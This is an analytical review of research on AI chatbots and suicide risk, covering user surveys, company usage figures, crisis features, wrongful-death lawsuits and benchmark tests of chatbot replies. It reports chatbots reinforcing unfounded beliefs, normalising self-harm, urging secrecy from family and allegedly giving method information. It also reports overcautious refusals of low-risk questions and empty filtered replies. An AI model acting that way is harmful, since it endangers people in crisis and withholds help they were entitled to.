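In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). They emailed randomly chosen users and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Thirteen open-ended questions covered subjects such as what was happening in the students' lives and how Replika had affected them. In their answers, 30 students (3%) volunteered that Replika had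 stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that Replika had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

The researchers did not ask every student about suicidal thoughts, so the 3% cannot be read as a success rate. The 30 students who credited Replika with stopping an attempt would be half of those with suicidal thoughts if 60 students had them, but only a tenth if 300 did. The researchers also did not ask everyone whether Replika had made such thoughts worse. Because students volunteered these answers, the 3% could also understate the benefit, since others may have had the same experience and not written about it.

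Maples and colleagues describe the 30 answers both as suicidal thoughts that Replika halted and as attempts that it prevented, which is a much bigger claim. The CDC estimates that about 15% of the adults who seriously thought about suicide in 2024 attempted it that year. At that rate, about 25 of the 30 students would not have made an attempt even without Replika. The true number may be lower, because students who had come close to an attempt were probably the most likely to mention it. None of the students could know what they would have done without the app, so their answers cannot establish how many lives it saved.

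Requiring a month's use also left out students who had tried Replika and given up on it, perhaps because it upset them. Replika worked differently from today's general-purpose chatbots. It mixed generated text with replies scripted by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred anyone who used certain words about suicide to a crisis line, so some of the 30 may also have had help from a trained responder.

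Elbarbary and colleagues still repeat the figure in the summary of their 2026 review, although they rate the survey as being of high concern for bias. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), by the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal, puts it alongside testimonials from people who believe that ChatGPT saved their lives. Freedenthal believes the people she has spoken to, but she calls such reports anecdotes. She also mentions a viral story, later found to be a hoax, about ChatGPT saving someone during a heart attack.

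### Fifty-three accounts of a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 respondents in 2025 through Mental Health America, a US charity, and asked each to describe their most memorable use of AI in a mental health crisis. They defined a crisis broadly, as an emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. The most common trigger was something involving another person (40%), such as a family fight or a partner's infidelity. Only four people (8%) described being actively suicidal at the time.

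Of the respondents, 32% had no professional or friend available at that moment, 33% feared that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. For some, the person they would normally have turned to was part of the crisis, including one respondent whose boyfriend was both their only support and the problem.

Afterwards, 60% did something that Ajmani and colleagues count as a positive action. Of all respondents, 22% used a coping skill that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which may have got some of them safely through the night. These figures do not show that the chatbot led anyone to act, since some people would have contacted their therapist anyway. Respondents were also asked about their most memorable conversation, which may have favoured conversations that went unusually well or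 badly.

None of the 53 respondents reported calling a crisis line, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person found the repeated suggestion frustrating and went to bed. With so few respondents, the true rate of calling could still be as high as about 6%. More than half had never tried a crisis line, so this group may also have been less likely to call than other people in crisis.

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health experts, mostly clinicians and advocates. They propose that a good response to a crisis makes the user more ready to take a positive step and less likely to act on any intention to harm themselves. Besides giving a hotline number, a chatbot might help the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. They reason that people who open a chatbot in a crisis are already looking for help but may not be ready to face another person. This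 approach would also let the chatbot keep helping after a user has refused a referral.

The proposal is plausible but untested. The study did not measure readiness, so it cannot show that people were more likely to act when a chatbot made them feel readier. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that such a conversation may be unsuitable when someone needs emergency help. The most dangerous part of a suicidal crisis may last only an hour or two, and a plan to see a friend the next day does little for someone who cannot stay safe that night. The plan may be more useful than a phone number to someone who can stay safe but would not call.

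### A survey of people at higher risk

The sample surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues more closely resembles people at risk of suicide. Of the 202 respondents, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

The most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). About 30% could not afford professional help, and a similar share could not get it soon enough. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so at least a fifth of respondents must have had someone they trusted and still used AI partly to avoid burdening or worrying people. Adolescents who injure themselves gave similar reasons in interviews for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*. One of them said that AI lacked emotional connection but was still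 "more personable than the 988 helpline".

These results may exaggerate how much the fear of burdening others matters compared with cost. The questionnaire offered four reasons involving other people but only two involving access to care, and people already in treatment are less likely to lack access. The answers also don't confirm the interpersonal theory of suicide, because not wanting to worry a friend is different from believing you are a liability to everyone.

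Respondents with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits from AI, but those with such thoughts reported more harm. The largest difference, a moderate 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.86), was in what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behaviour, which covers three kinds of experience. Of all respondents, 46.0% said a chatbot had at some point reinforced an unfounded belief, 28.2% said one had encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour, and 14.4% said one had discouraged them from talking to other people or suggested keeping a secret from them. At least one of the three had happened to 44.1% of those without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

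Exposure to harmful behaviour had no clear association with how often respondents used AI for emotional support (r = 0.07), so heavier use may not explain why people at higher risk reported more bad replies. The content of the conversations may matter more. A chatbot can reinforce a paranoid belief that someone describes, a risk that doesn't arise when someone asks how to tell their boss they are stressed. People in severe distress may also remember the same reply as worse than others would. Without transcripts, researchers can't separate these explanations.

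Among the 107 survey respondents who rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as a very or extremely important goal, 65 (61%) said AI helped them achieve it often or almost every time. This is probably the most encouraging figure in the survey, but of the eight goals respondents rated, this one had the largest gap between how important it was and how often AI helped. Judging by the percentages in the paper, roughly a third of the 107 had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, so not all of the 65 were describing help with a suicidal crisis.

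### Referrals and the wish for a human

Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable association between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support and the user contacting a professional. But suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). These associations do not establish that chatbots should recommend friends before hotlines.

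The chatbots' suggestions may not have led people to seek help. People with close friends may mention them, which prompts the chatbot to suggest contacting them, and they are more likely to contact those friends anyway. Suggesting a friend was also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggesting a professional was. This makes more sense if some respondents were readier than others to contact anybody than if the suggestion itself made the difference. The result for professional referrals may be weak because people who see a therapist every week will contact a professional whatever a chatbot suggests. Being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting one.

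Respondents then ranked six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Their favourite acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. They were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

Three of the replies centred on crisis resources or a handover to a human, and three put conversation first. Varadarajan and colleagues scored each respondent's preference between the two kinds. A score of +3 means someone ranked all three resource or handover replies above the others, and −3 means the reverse. The average was +1.30 among people who had no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who did, and +0.07 among people with two or more signs of high risk.

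The people at highest risk were therefore almost evenly split between the two approaches, and did not reject escalation outright. They were also judging a reply to an imaginary person. People may want something different in a crisis from what they prefer when calm, and neither preference necessarily matches what would keep them safe. But a system that automatically hands over every user would be acting against the wishes of many of the people it is meant for, and some of them might stop telling it about suicidal thoughts.

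### Alongside other help or instead of it

If people used chatbots instead of contacting friends and therapists, they may have missed out on better help despite the relief they reported. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a survey of 1,805 US adults under 50. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least one day a week. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year were no more likely than others to use it this often (adjusted odds ratio 1.03), but they were more likely to be heavy users (2.42, confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95). Heavy use meant, for example, half an hour or more on five or six days a week.

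Ueda and colleagues then asked the 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they had done so more or less often since they started using AI.

| | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (511 people) | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| In care now (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In care only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| With suicidal thoughts in the past year (120) | 30.0% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
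| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Overall, twice as many people reported seeing professionals less often as reported seeing them more often, but among people currently in care, increases were more common than decreases. Much of the overall decline comes from former patients. The question is a poor test for them because anyone who finished therapy after starting to use AI would truthfully answer "less often", whatever their reason for stopping. The figure for heavy users is more worrying, but it comes from only 83 people, and some may have turned to AI because they had lost a therapist.

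Young people also seem to use chatbots alongside care. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have done so (adjusted odds ratio 1.89, confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). But 63.3% of those who had asked for advice had told nobody about it, and a doctor or parent who doesn't know about these conversations can't correct bad advice.

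Both surveys cover mental health in general. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends, family or professionals. Willingness to use a chatbot was mostly unrelated to willingness to seek help from people, though participants who were more willing to use one were less willing to turn to friends and more willing to turn to a partner. With so few participants, the results for friends and partners could easily be due to chance. Intentions also may not predict what people do in a crisis.

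The available surveys therefore do not support the claim that chatbots generally draw people away from human help, but they don't rule out that this happens to heavy users, who are also more likely to be suicidal. One respondent to Varadarajan and colleagues' survey described AI as a steady resource that had not replaced other people. Another, aged 21, wanted to stop using it and thought they had pushed people away for fear of being a burden. In the whole survey, 16.3% said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

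### What survivors' accounts can establish

Surveys can't include people who died by suicide, and this gap is easy to underestimate because it barely changes the percentages. Suppose that 100,000 people talk to a chatbot during a crisis and that 200 of them would have died by suicide without it. If the chatbot prevents 50 of those deaths, 150 people die. If it causes 50 more, 250 die. In either case, a random sample of 202 people from the original 100,000 would include, on average, fewer than one person who died. The survivors' answers could therefore look the same whether the chatbot prevented 50 deaths or caused 50 more.

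Self-selection could distort the results in either direction. People who respond to an advertisement about AI and mental health may have had unusually good or bad experiences, and people willing to discuss suicide with researchers may be more open than most. In *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a British survey of patients with suicidal thoughts, 84% had told someone about those thoughts, compared with 44% in a meta-analysis. The researchers suggest self-selection as one reason for the difference.

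Memory can also distort these reports. People looking back on a crisis know they survived it, and may credit whatever they were doing when it eased, whether or not it helped.

Differences in severity can make chatbots look harmful. People with suicidal thoughts are more likely to be heavy users, so heavy users would be doing worse on average even if chatbots had no effect. Statistical adjustment only partly solves this. Varadarajan and colleagues adjusted some of their results for distress over the past 30 days, but two people with the same score may have differed greatly in how bad their worst night was.

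Personal accounts are much better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens or what it causes. More than a quarter of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour. Even if many misremembered or misread the reply, it is very unlikely that all did, so chatbots almost certainly do this with real users as well as in researchers' test conversations. Similarly, the accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected are good evidence that some people go on to a therapist or a friend after talking to a chatbot.

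People know more about why they opened a chatbot than about what would have happened if they hadn't. About one in five of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents had used AI because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if the respondent was admitted to hospital. A crisis line number or an immediate connection to a responder would not have addressed that worry unless someone also asked who could stay with the husband.

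## Usage data, deaths and lawsuits from deployed chatbots

Unlike surveys, chatbot companies' records include people who died by suicide, but the companies publish very little from these records. Most of what the public knows about real users in crisis comes from one estimate by OpenAI, companies' descriptions of their safety features, and cases that families, survivors and lawyers have made public.

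### How many users talk about suicide

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026 would be 1.8 million.

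To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of risk, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and looked for those signs in real conversations. It calls the result an initial analysis that may "change materially". Because the signs are rare, small errors in detection can change the estimate a lot. OpenAI says that a system sensitive enough to find most of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones, but it doesn't say how often its own system misses risky conversations or flags harmless ones.

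Suppose OpenAI's system flags 1,500 out of a million users, or 0.15%. It could have found 800 of the 1,000 users who talked about suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flagged 700 others. Or it could have found 1,400 of 2,500 such users, and wrongly flagged 100 others. The published figure would be the same in both cases unless OpenAI measured these errors and corrected for them.

OpenAI also estimates that a model update reduced replies that fell short of its own standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It does not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad replies. ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. This misreads a 91% score on test conversations that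 OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, and the score covered more than referrals to help.

OpenAI published two further updates in May 2026, but neither gives a new estimate of how many users are at risk. One, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes short safety notes that carry over between chats and reports better results in internal tests. Even a new estimate might not show whether the problem had grown, because OpenAI has warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

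Anthropic, Google and Character.AI, which runs a service for talking to fictional characters, don't seem to have published an equivalent figure. Anthropic could probably produce one, since it has analysed a sample of a million Claude conversations to see what personal guidance people seek.

In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel describes a study by Slingshot of its purpose-built chatbot, Ash. A language model sorted 20,000 real conversations and marked 800 as high-risk. Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and judged 80 to be high-risk, though Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of those. Insel therefore counts three missed conversations out of 800, or 0.38%. But the software missed 80 of the 536 conversations that either it or the clinicians identified as high-risk, or 15%. Ash replied appropriately in most of those 80, but a system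 that relied on the software to alert a person would not have sent an alert for any of them. Insel acknowledges that the figures also exclude any high-risk conversations that the language model missed in its first sort.

### Crisis features and their use

The most common safety feature is a link to a crisis line. In Claude, a separate detection system displays a banner when a conversation seems to involve suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the banner links to helplines and to a five-minute safety plan from Koko, a non-profit, and that neither the helplines nor Koko receives any of the conversation. A user who calls must therefore explain their situation again. Gemini has a "one-touch" card for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* reports that this option stays available for the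 rest of the conversation.

Insel notes there is little evidence that such links work. In the one study of uptake he knew of, about a third of users said they would follow through. Nobody checked whether they did, and he thinks far fewer probably did.

Other features alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name another adult in their settings. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send a short alert, which leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, but a crisis can peak so quickly that even a prompt alert may leave the contact little time to act.

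OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT's feature for naming a crisis contact in advance has had "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer who signed up as a new user saw no mention of the feature, and that it did not work in voice mode. People in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts had said they would want to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about such thoughts, since many of them believe they are a burden. If she is right, people who confide only in a chatbot will be the least likely to use the feature.

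Parents can receive similar alerts if they link their account to their child's. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested these alerts on more than a dozen new accounts. Testers posing as teenagers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. On accounts with weeks of such conversations, the testers received four alerts in all. Two came within an hour, one after three hours and one after three days. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

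OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked longer, but it did not say how many. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history and, apparently, had also been linked for a long time, so the test cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Under either explanation, a parent who links accounts on the night they become worried may not get an alert until the next morning. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists what remains unknown, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often they fail.

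OpenAI found that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. This is the nearest thing to a published effect, but some of the teenagers would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group. Also, few of the teenagers who saw a reminder are likely to have been in crisis.

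### Deaths and lawsuits

According to Speaking of Suicide, by December 2025 news reports had linked 11 suicides to chatbot use since March 2023, and eight families had sued OpenAI over a relative's suicide or mental health crisis. More lawsuits have followed, and in August 2026 ABC7's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) described "a string of lawsuits" against the company over young people who were harmed or died. Google faces similar claims, including an allegation that Gemini encouraged a man to take his own life in 2025.

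One of the first cases concerned Sewell Setzer III, who died in Florida in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the service's characters, and that it failed to direct him to help when he mentioned suicide. The companies contested the claims, then agreed in January 2026 to settle. A settlement means that no court rules on whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

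Adam Raine died in California in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had given him information about methods. In its court reply, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

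The parents' allegations and OpenAI's count of referrals could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give a dangerous reply in the same conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that its software has sometimes underestimated the severity of content and so failed to block it.

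Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, and her parents chose not to sue. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but that they, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry.

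ChatGPT had suggested 988 to Laura Reiley's daughter, but it is unclear whether she contacted the crisis line. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, refuse harmful requests, and encourage people to contact someone they trust or a crisis service.

A transcript like this can show a missed chance to get help. For months, Rottenberg told ChatGPT what nobody around her knew, so nobody could act on it. A transcript can also show how a chatbot might do harm, for example by agreeing that a user's family would be better off without them. Developers can look for the same failure elsewhere and fix it without proving that it caused a death.

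But a transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Rottenberg might have told her therapist or, like many people who die by suicide, told nobody. Her mother knew her well and may be right, but the log cannot confirm it. A transcript also omits most of a person's life, including illness, losses and conversations with other people, any of which may have contributed.

### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

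Speaking of Suicide also collects accounts of chatbots helping suicidal people. One woman told the Boston Globe that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times. A reader whose partner had died by suicide wrote that it helped to say she was suicidal "and not have someone call the police". The prospect of an alert to a relative might have discouraged her from saying so.

The fullest account is an anonymous essay by a software engineer who describes herself as a wife and mother. Her suicidal thoughts were so intense that she set an alarm for every three minutes and tried to last until the next one. She then decided to end her life and showed ChatGPT her suicide note. ChatGPT argued against each of her reasons for dying, using what she had told it in earlier conversations. She had confided in nobody else, and she credits it with saving her life.

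This account calls for the same caution as Reiley's belief that ChatGPT kept her daughter silent. Sharing the note may have been a sign that part of the writer wanted to be stopped. But the quoted replies show a plausible way a chatbot could help. The chatbot answered her note with details from her own life, which someone who had just met her could not have done.

Both women confided only in ChatGPT, and one died and the other lived. Their conversations and their lives also differed, so comparing the two cases cannot show whether confiding in a chatbot raises or lowers the risk of suicide.

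### Why the number of deaths cannot settle the question

About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had this average risk and the chatbot had no effect on it, about 108,000 would die by suicide each year, or nearly 300 a day. Some would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide shortly before. Insel likewise points out that some people in therapy die by suicide. Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the previous week. Few people would conclude that seeing a professional causes suicide.

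If ChatGPT prevented 5% of these deaths, the total would be 102,600, and newspapers could still report a new case every day. If it increased them by 5%, the total would be 113,400. Determining whether ChatGPT reduces or increases deaths requires knowing how many users would have died without it. The figure of 108,000 is only a rough guess, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. If their risk without the chatbot were 8 per 100,000, the expected number would be 96,000, and a count of 102,600 would suggest that the chatbot was increasing deaths.

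The small number of deaths publicly linked to chatbots does not show that chatbots are safe either. Rottenberg's family learned of her conversations only because a friend looked, and other families may never check. Public cases are also unrepresentative. Families are more likely to sue when the chatbot gave many dangerous replies than when it responded well, and if a chatbot prevents a death, there is no record of it unless the survivor describes what happened.

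A company can be at fault when its chatbot encourages someone to die, even if the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes, just as a therapist can be negligent even though therapy helps most patients.

### What California requires companies to report

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop with AI companies and clinicians, that legal sensitivity and competition limit what the companies share. California's Senate Bill 243 will require some of them to disclose a little more. The law has applied since January 2026 to "companion chatbots", broadly those that can meet a user's social needs, and excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. How far it covers general-purpose chatbots is debatable.

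Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anthropic has published a similar protocol for Claude, though it does not mention the law. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, without including any personal information about users.

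These will be the first regular figures of their kind, but they will be hard to interpret. A company's total could rise because more users are in danger, because it has more users, or because its software has become more sensitive. Totals from different companies may not be comparable. Claude's banner also appears in conversations about fiction that centres on suicide, and once shown, it stays hidden for about two hours. Another chatbot might show a referral after every worrying message, so 100 referrals could come from 100 people or from one person in one night. The law does not require companies to count the people in danger their software missed, or to find out whether anyone contacted the service. Learning whether those users survived would require linking usage data to health records.

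## Tests of chatbot replies to simulated people in crisis

Companies release few real crisis conversations, and most trials exclude people in crisis, so much of what researchers know about how chatbots reply to suicidal users comes from simulations. A researcher writes the user's messages in advance or has a second AI model play the user. Clinicians, or AI models acting as judges, then check the replies against criteria such as whether the chatbot recognised the danger and recommended a crisis line. Researchers can send the same messages to many chatbots and repeat the test when a new version comes out.

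### The first tests

According to HealthDay (2025), Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. Elbarbary and colleagues report that, across the 9,000 replies, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots answered the very-high-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the three levels in between.

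Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to newer models in *Beyond Simulations*. GPT-5.2 directly answered all the very-low-risk questions, 66% of the medium-risk ones, 56% of the high-risk ones and almost none of the very-high-risk ones. The middle of the scale was still a problem, and newer versions were not steadily better. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of the high-risk questions, and GPT-5.1 answered 79%.

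A direct answer can be appropriate, however. One medium-risk question comes from someone who is having suicidal thoughts and wants advice, and that person needs an answer. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot, the maker of Ash, and their summary treats direct answers as "enabling or harmful content". Ash gave direct answers 11% of the time overall, compared with 54% to 68% for the GPT models. But it directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, which looks more like excessive caution than safety.

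Another early test, by Pichowicz and colleagues in 2025, covered 29 commercial mental-health chatbots. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis.

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers from this period, using a search that ran to December 2025. Chatbots were generally good at empathy and seldom gave overtly harmful replies unless testers tried to get around their safeguards. They did worst when the user's risk was moderate or the message was ambiguous, and they often took several turns to recommend a crisis service. No chatbot advised limiting access to lethal means without being asked. Some of these findings are already out of date.

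### How DistressBench scores a reply

DistressBench, by Rein and colleagues at the company Scale AI, is a much more detailed test. In nearly all of its 718 conversations, the user sends either one message or three. Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, which clinicians weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. Three AI judges vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets, as a percentage of the total weight.

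In an invented example, a user writes that they cannot see a way through the night and mentions a sister who lives nearby. The chatbot replies kindly, takes the danger seriously and gives the 988 crisis line number, but suggests nothing else.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the user may be suicidal | 18 | Yes |
| Gives the number for 988 | 18 | Yes |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 16 | Yes |
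| Suggests asking the sister to come over tonight | 14 | No |
| Shows warmth without agreeing that things are hopeless | 12 | Yes |
| Offers a practical step to ease the next hour | 12 | No |
| Does not lecture the user | 6 | Yes |
| Mentions that it is not a clinician | 4 | No |

The reply earns 70 of the 100 points, which is close to the median for the 25 models, 71.4% of the weighted criteria. The best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations and the median model in 2.3%, so almost any chatbot will look inadequate under an all-or-nothing standard.

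The models were better at avoiding mistakes than at taking useful steps. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria about not lecturing the user and 94.5% of those about avoiding harmful suggestions. It met 70.3% of those about directing people to help and only 46.0% of those about de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce distress. Scores barely changed with the urgency of the situation. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which distress was escalating but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test for harmful content alone would have counted all of these empty replies as safe.

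### What the missed steps were

The invented reply above gave the 988 number but left out the sister, so it would count towards the 35.3% of recognised crises in which a model missed a step in directing the user to help.

Most of the real cases were similar. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77.0%. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to help in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis. In roughly another 4%, they mentioned one earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one that counted in the test. A real user could still scroll up and find it.

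*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article that appears to describe the same study, makes the result sound worse. Its summary says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", but in the study incomplete referrals were common and missing ones were rare.

The missing steps could still matter. A reply that mentions only the crisis line gives no acceptable option to someone who will not call a stranger but might ask a sister to come over.

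### Why 98.7% is not a human benchmark

Rein and colleagues also scored a model answer for each conversation, which clinicians had written or revised with the rubric in front of them. These answers met 98.7% of the weighted criteria, ten points more than the best chatbot's replies. The chatbots did not have the rubric, so the gap is not a fair measure of how much better clinicians would do.

For most conversations, a clinician wrote the user's messages and some notes, and an AI model drafted a rubric from them. The clinician then revised the rubric, often heavily. The same AI model used the revised rubric to draft an answer, which the clinician also revised. Because the answers were written with the rubric in hand, their 98.7% score is unsurprising. It shows that a single reply can meet almost all the criteria, but not how well a clinician would do without the rubric or how well a crisis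 line volunteer would do on a live call. In the monitored calls of 2003 and 2004, responders failed to ask about suicide half the time.

The scoring also favours long replies. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model, and a simple adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too large, since a safety plan needs more words. But a person in acute distress may not read 747 words, and the score doesn't measure whether they would.

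Some criteria are also open to dispute. In nearly every rubric, chatbots earn credit for stating that they are not clinicians, but it is unknown whether this helps someone who is suicidal. The rubrics include this criterion because the AI model that drafted them was instructed to add it. The median model met only 8.3% of these criteria.

Rein and colleagues showed each model one of its own replies beside another that met a criterion the first had missed. For 85.0% of the lost marks, the model did not pick the other reply as the better message, but could tell which reply met the criterion once told what the criterion was. The models therefore seem to lose most of these marks because they apply a different standard from the criteria, not because they cannot tell the replies apart. The test cannot show which standard is better for the user.

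### When the user says no

Many people in crisis decline a referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond to such refusals in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user began by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The user refused each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, until a reply contained no such recommendation. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

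The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly always named a specific service. This is a clear improvement on the delays that Kelly and colleagues found. But every user in this test spoke openly about death or suicide, so the result does not show that chatbots have become better at responding to ambiguous messages.

The chatbots behaved very differently after the first refusal. Persistence, the average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help, ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table gives results for six of the 17 chatbots.

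| | Still recommended help after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Recommended it again after the change of subject (% of conversations) | Asked about safety (% of replies to refusals) | Advised limiting access to means (% of replies to refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 89.3 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 54.7 | 99.2 | 83.2 |
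| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 34.0 | 98.4 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 1.3 | 83.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 28.9 |

A chatbot could score low on persistence and still address the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral after one refusal, but it asked about the user's safety in the same reply and recommended help again later in three-quarters of conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. On this measure, a chatbot that spent one reply listening before returning to the referral would get the same low score as one that never mentioned it again.

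By September 2026, several chatbots routinely advised limiting access to lethal means, a clear improvement since the review by Kelly and colleagues (last column).

Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of chatbots in five pairs, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs and only slightly in the other three. A user's stated intention to act raised average persistence only modestly, from 3.01 refusals to 4.27.

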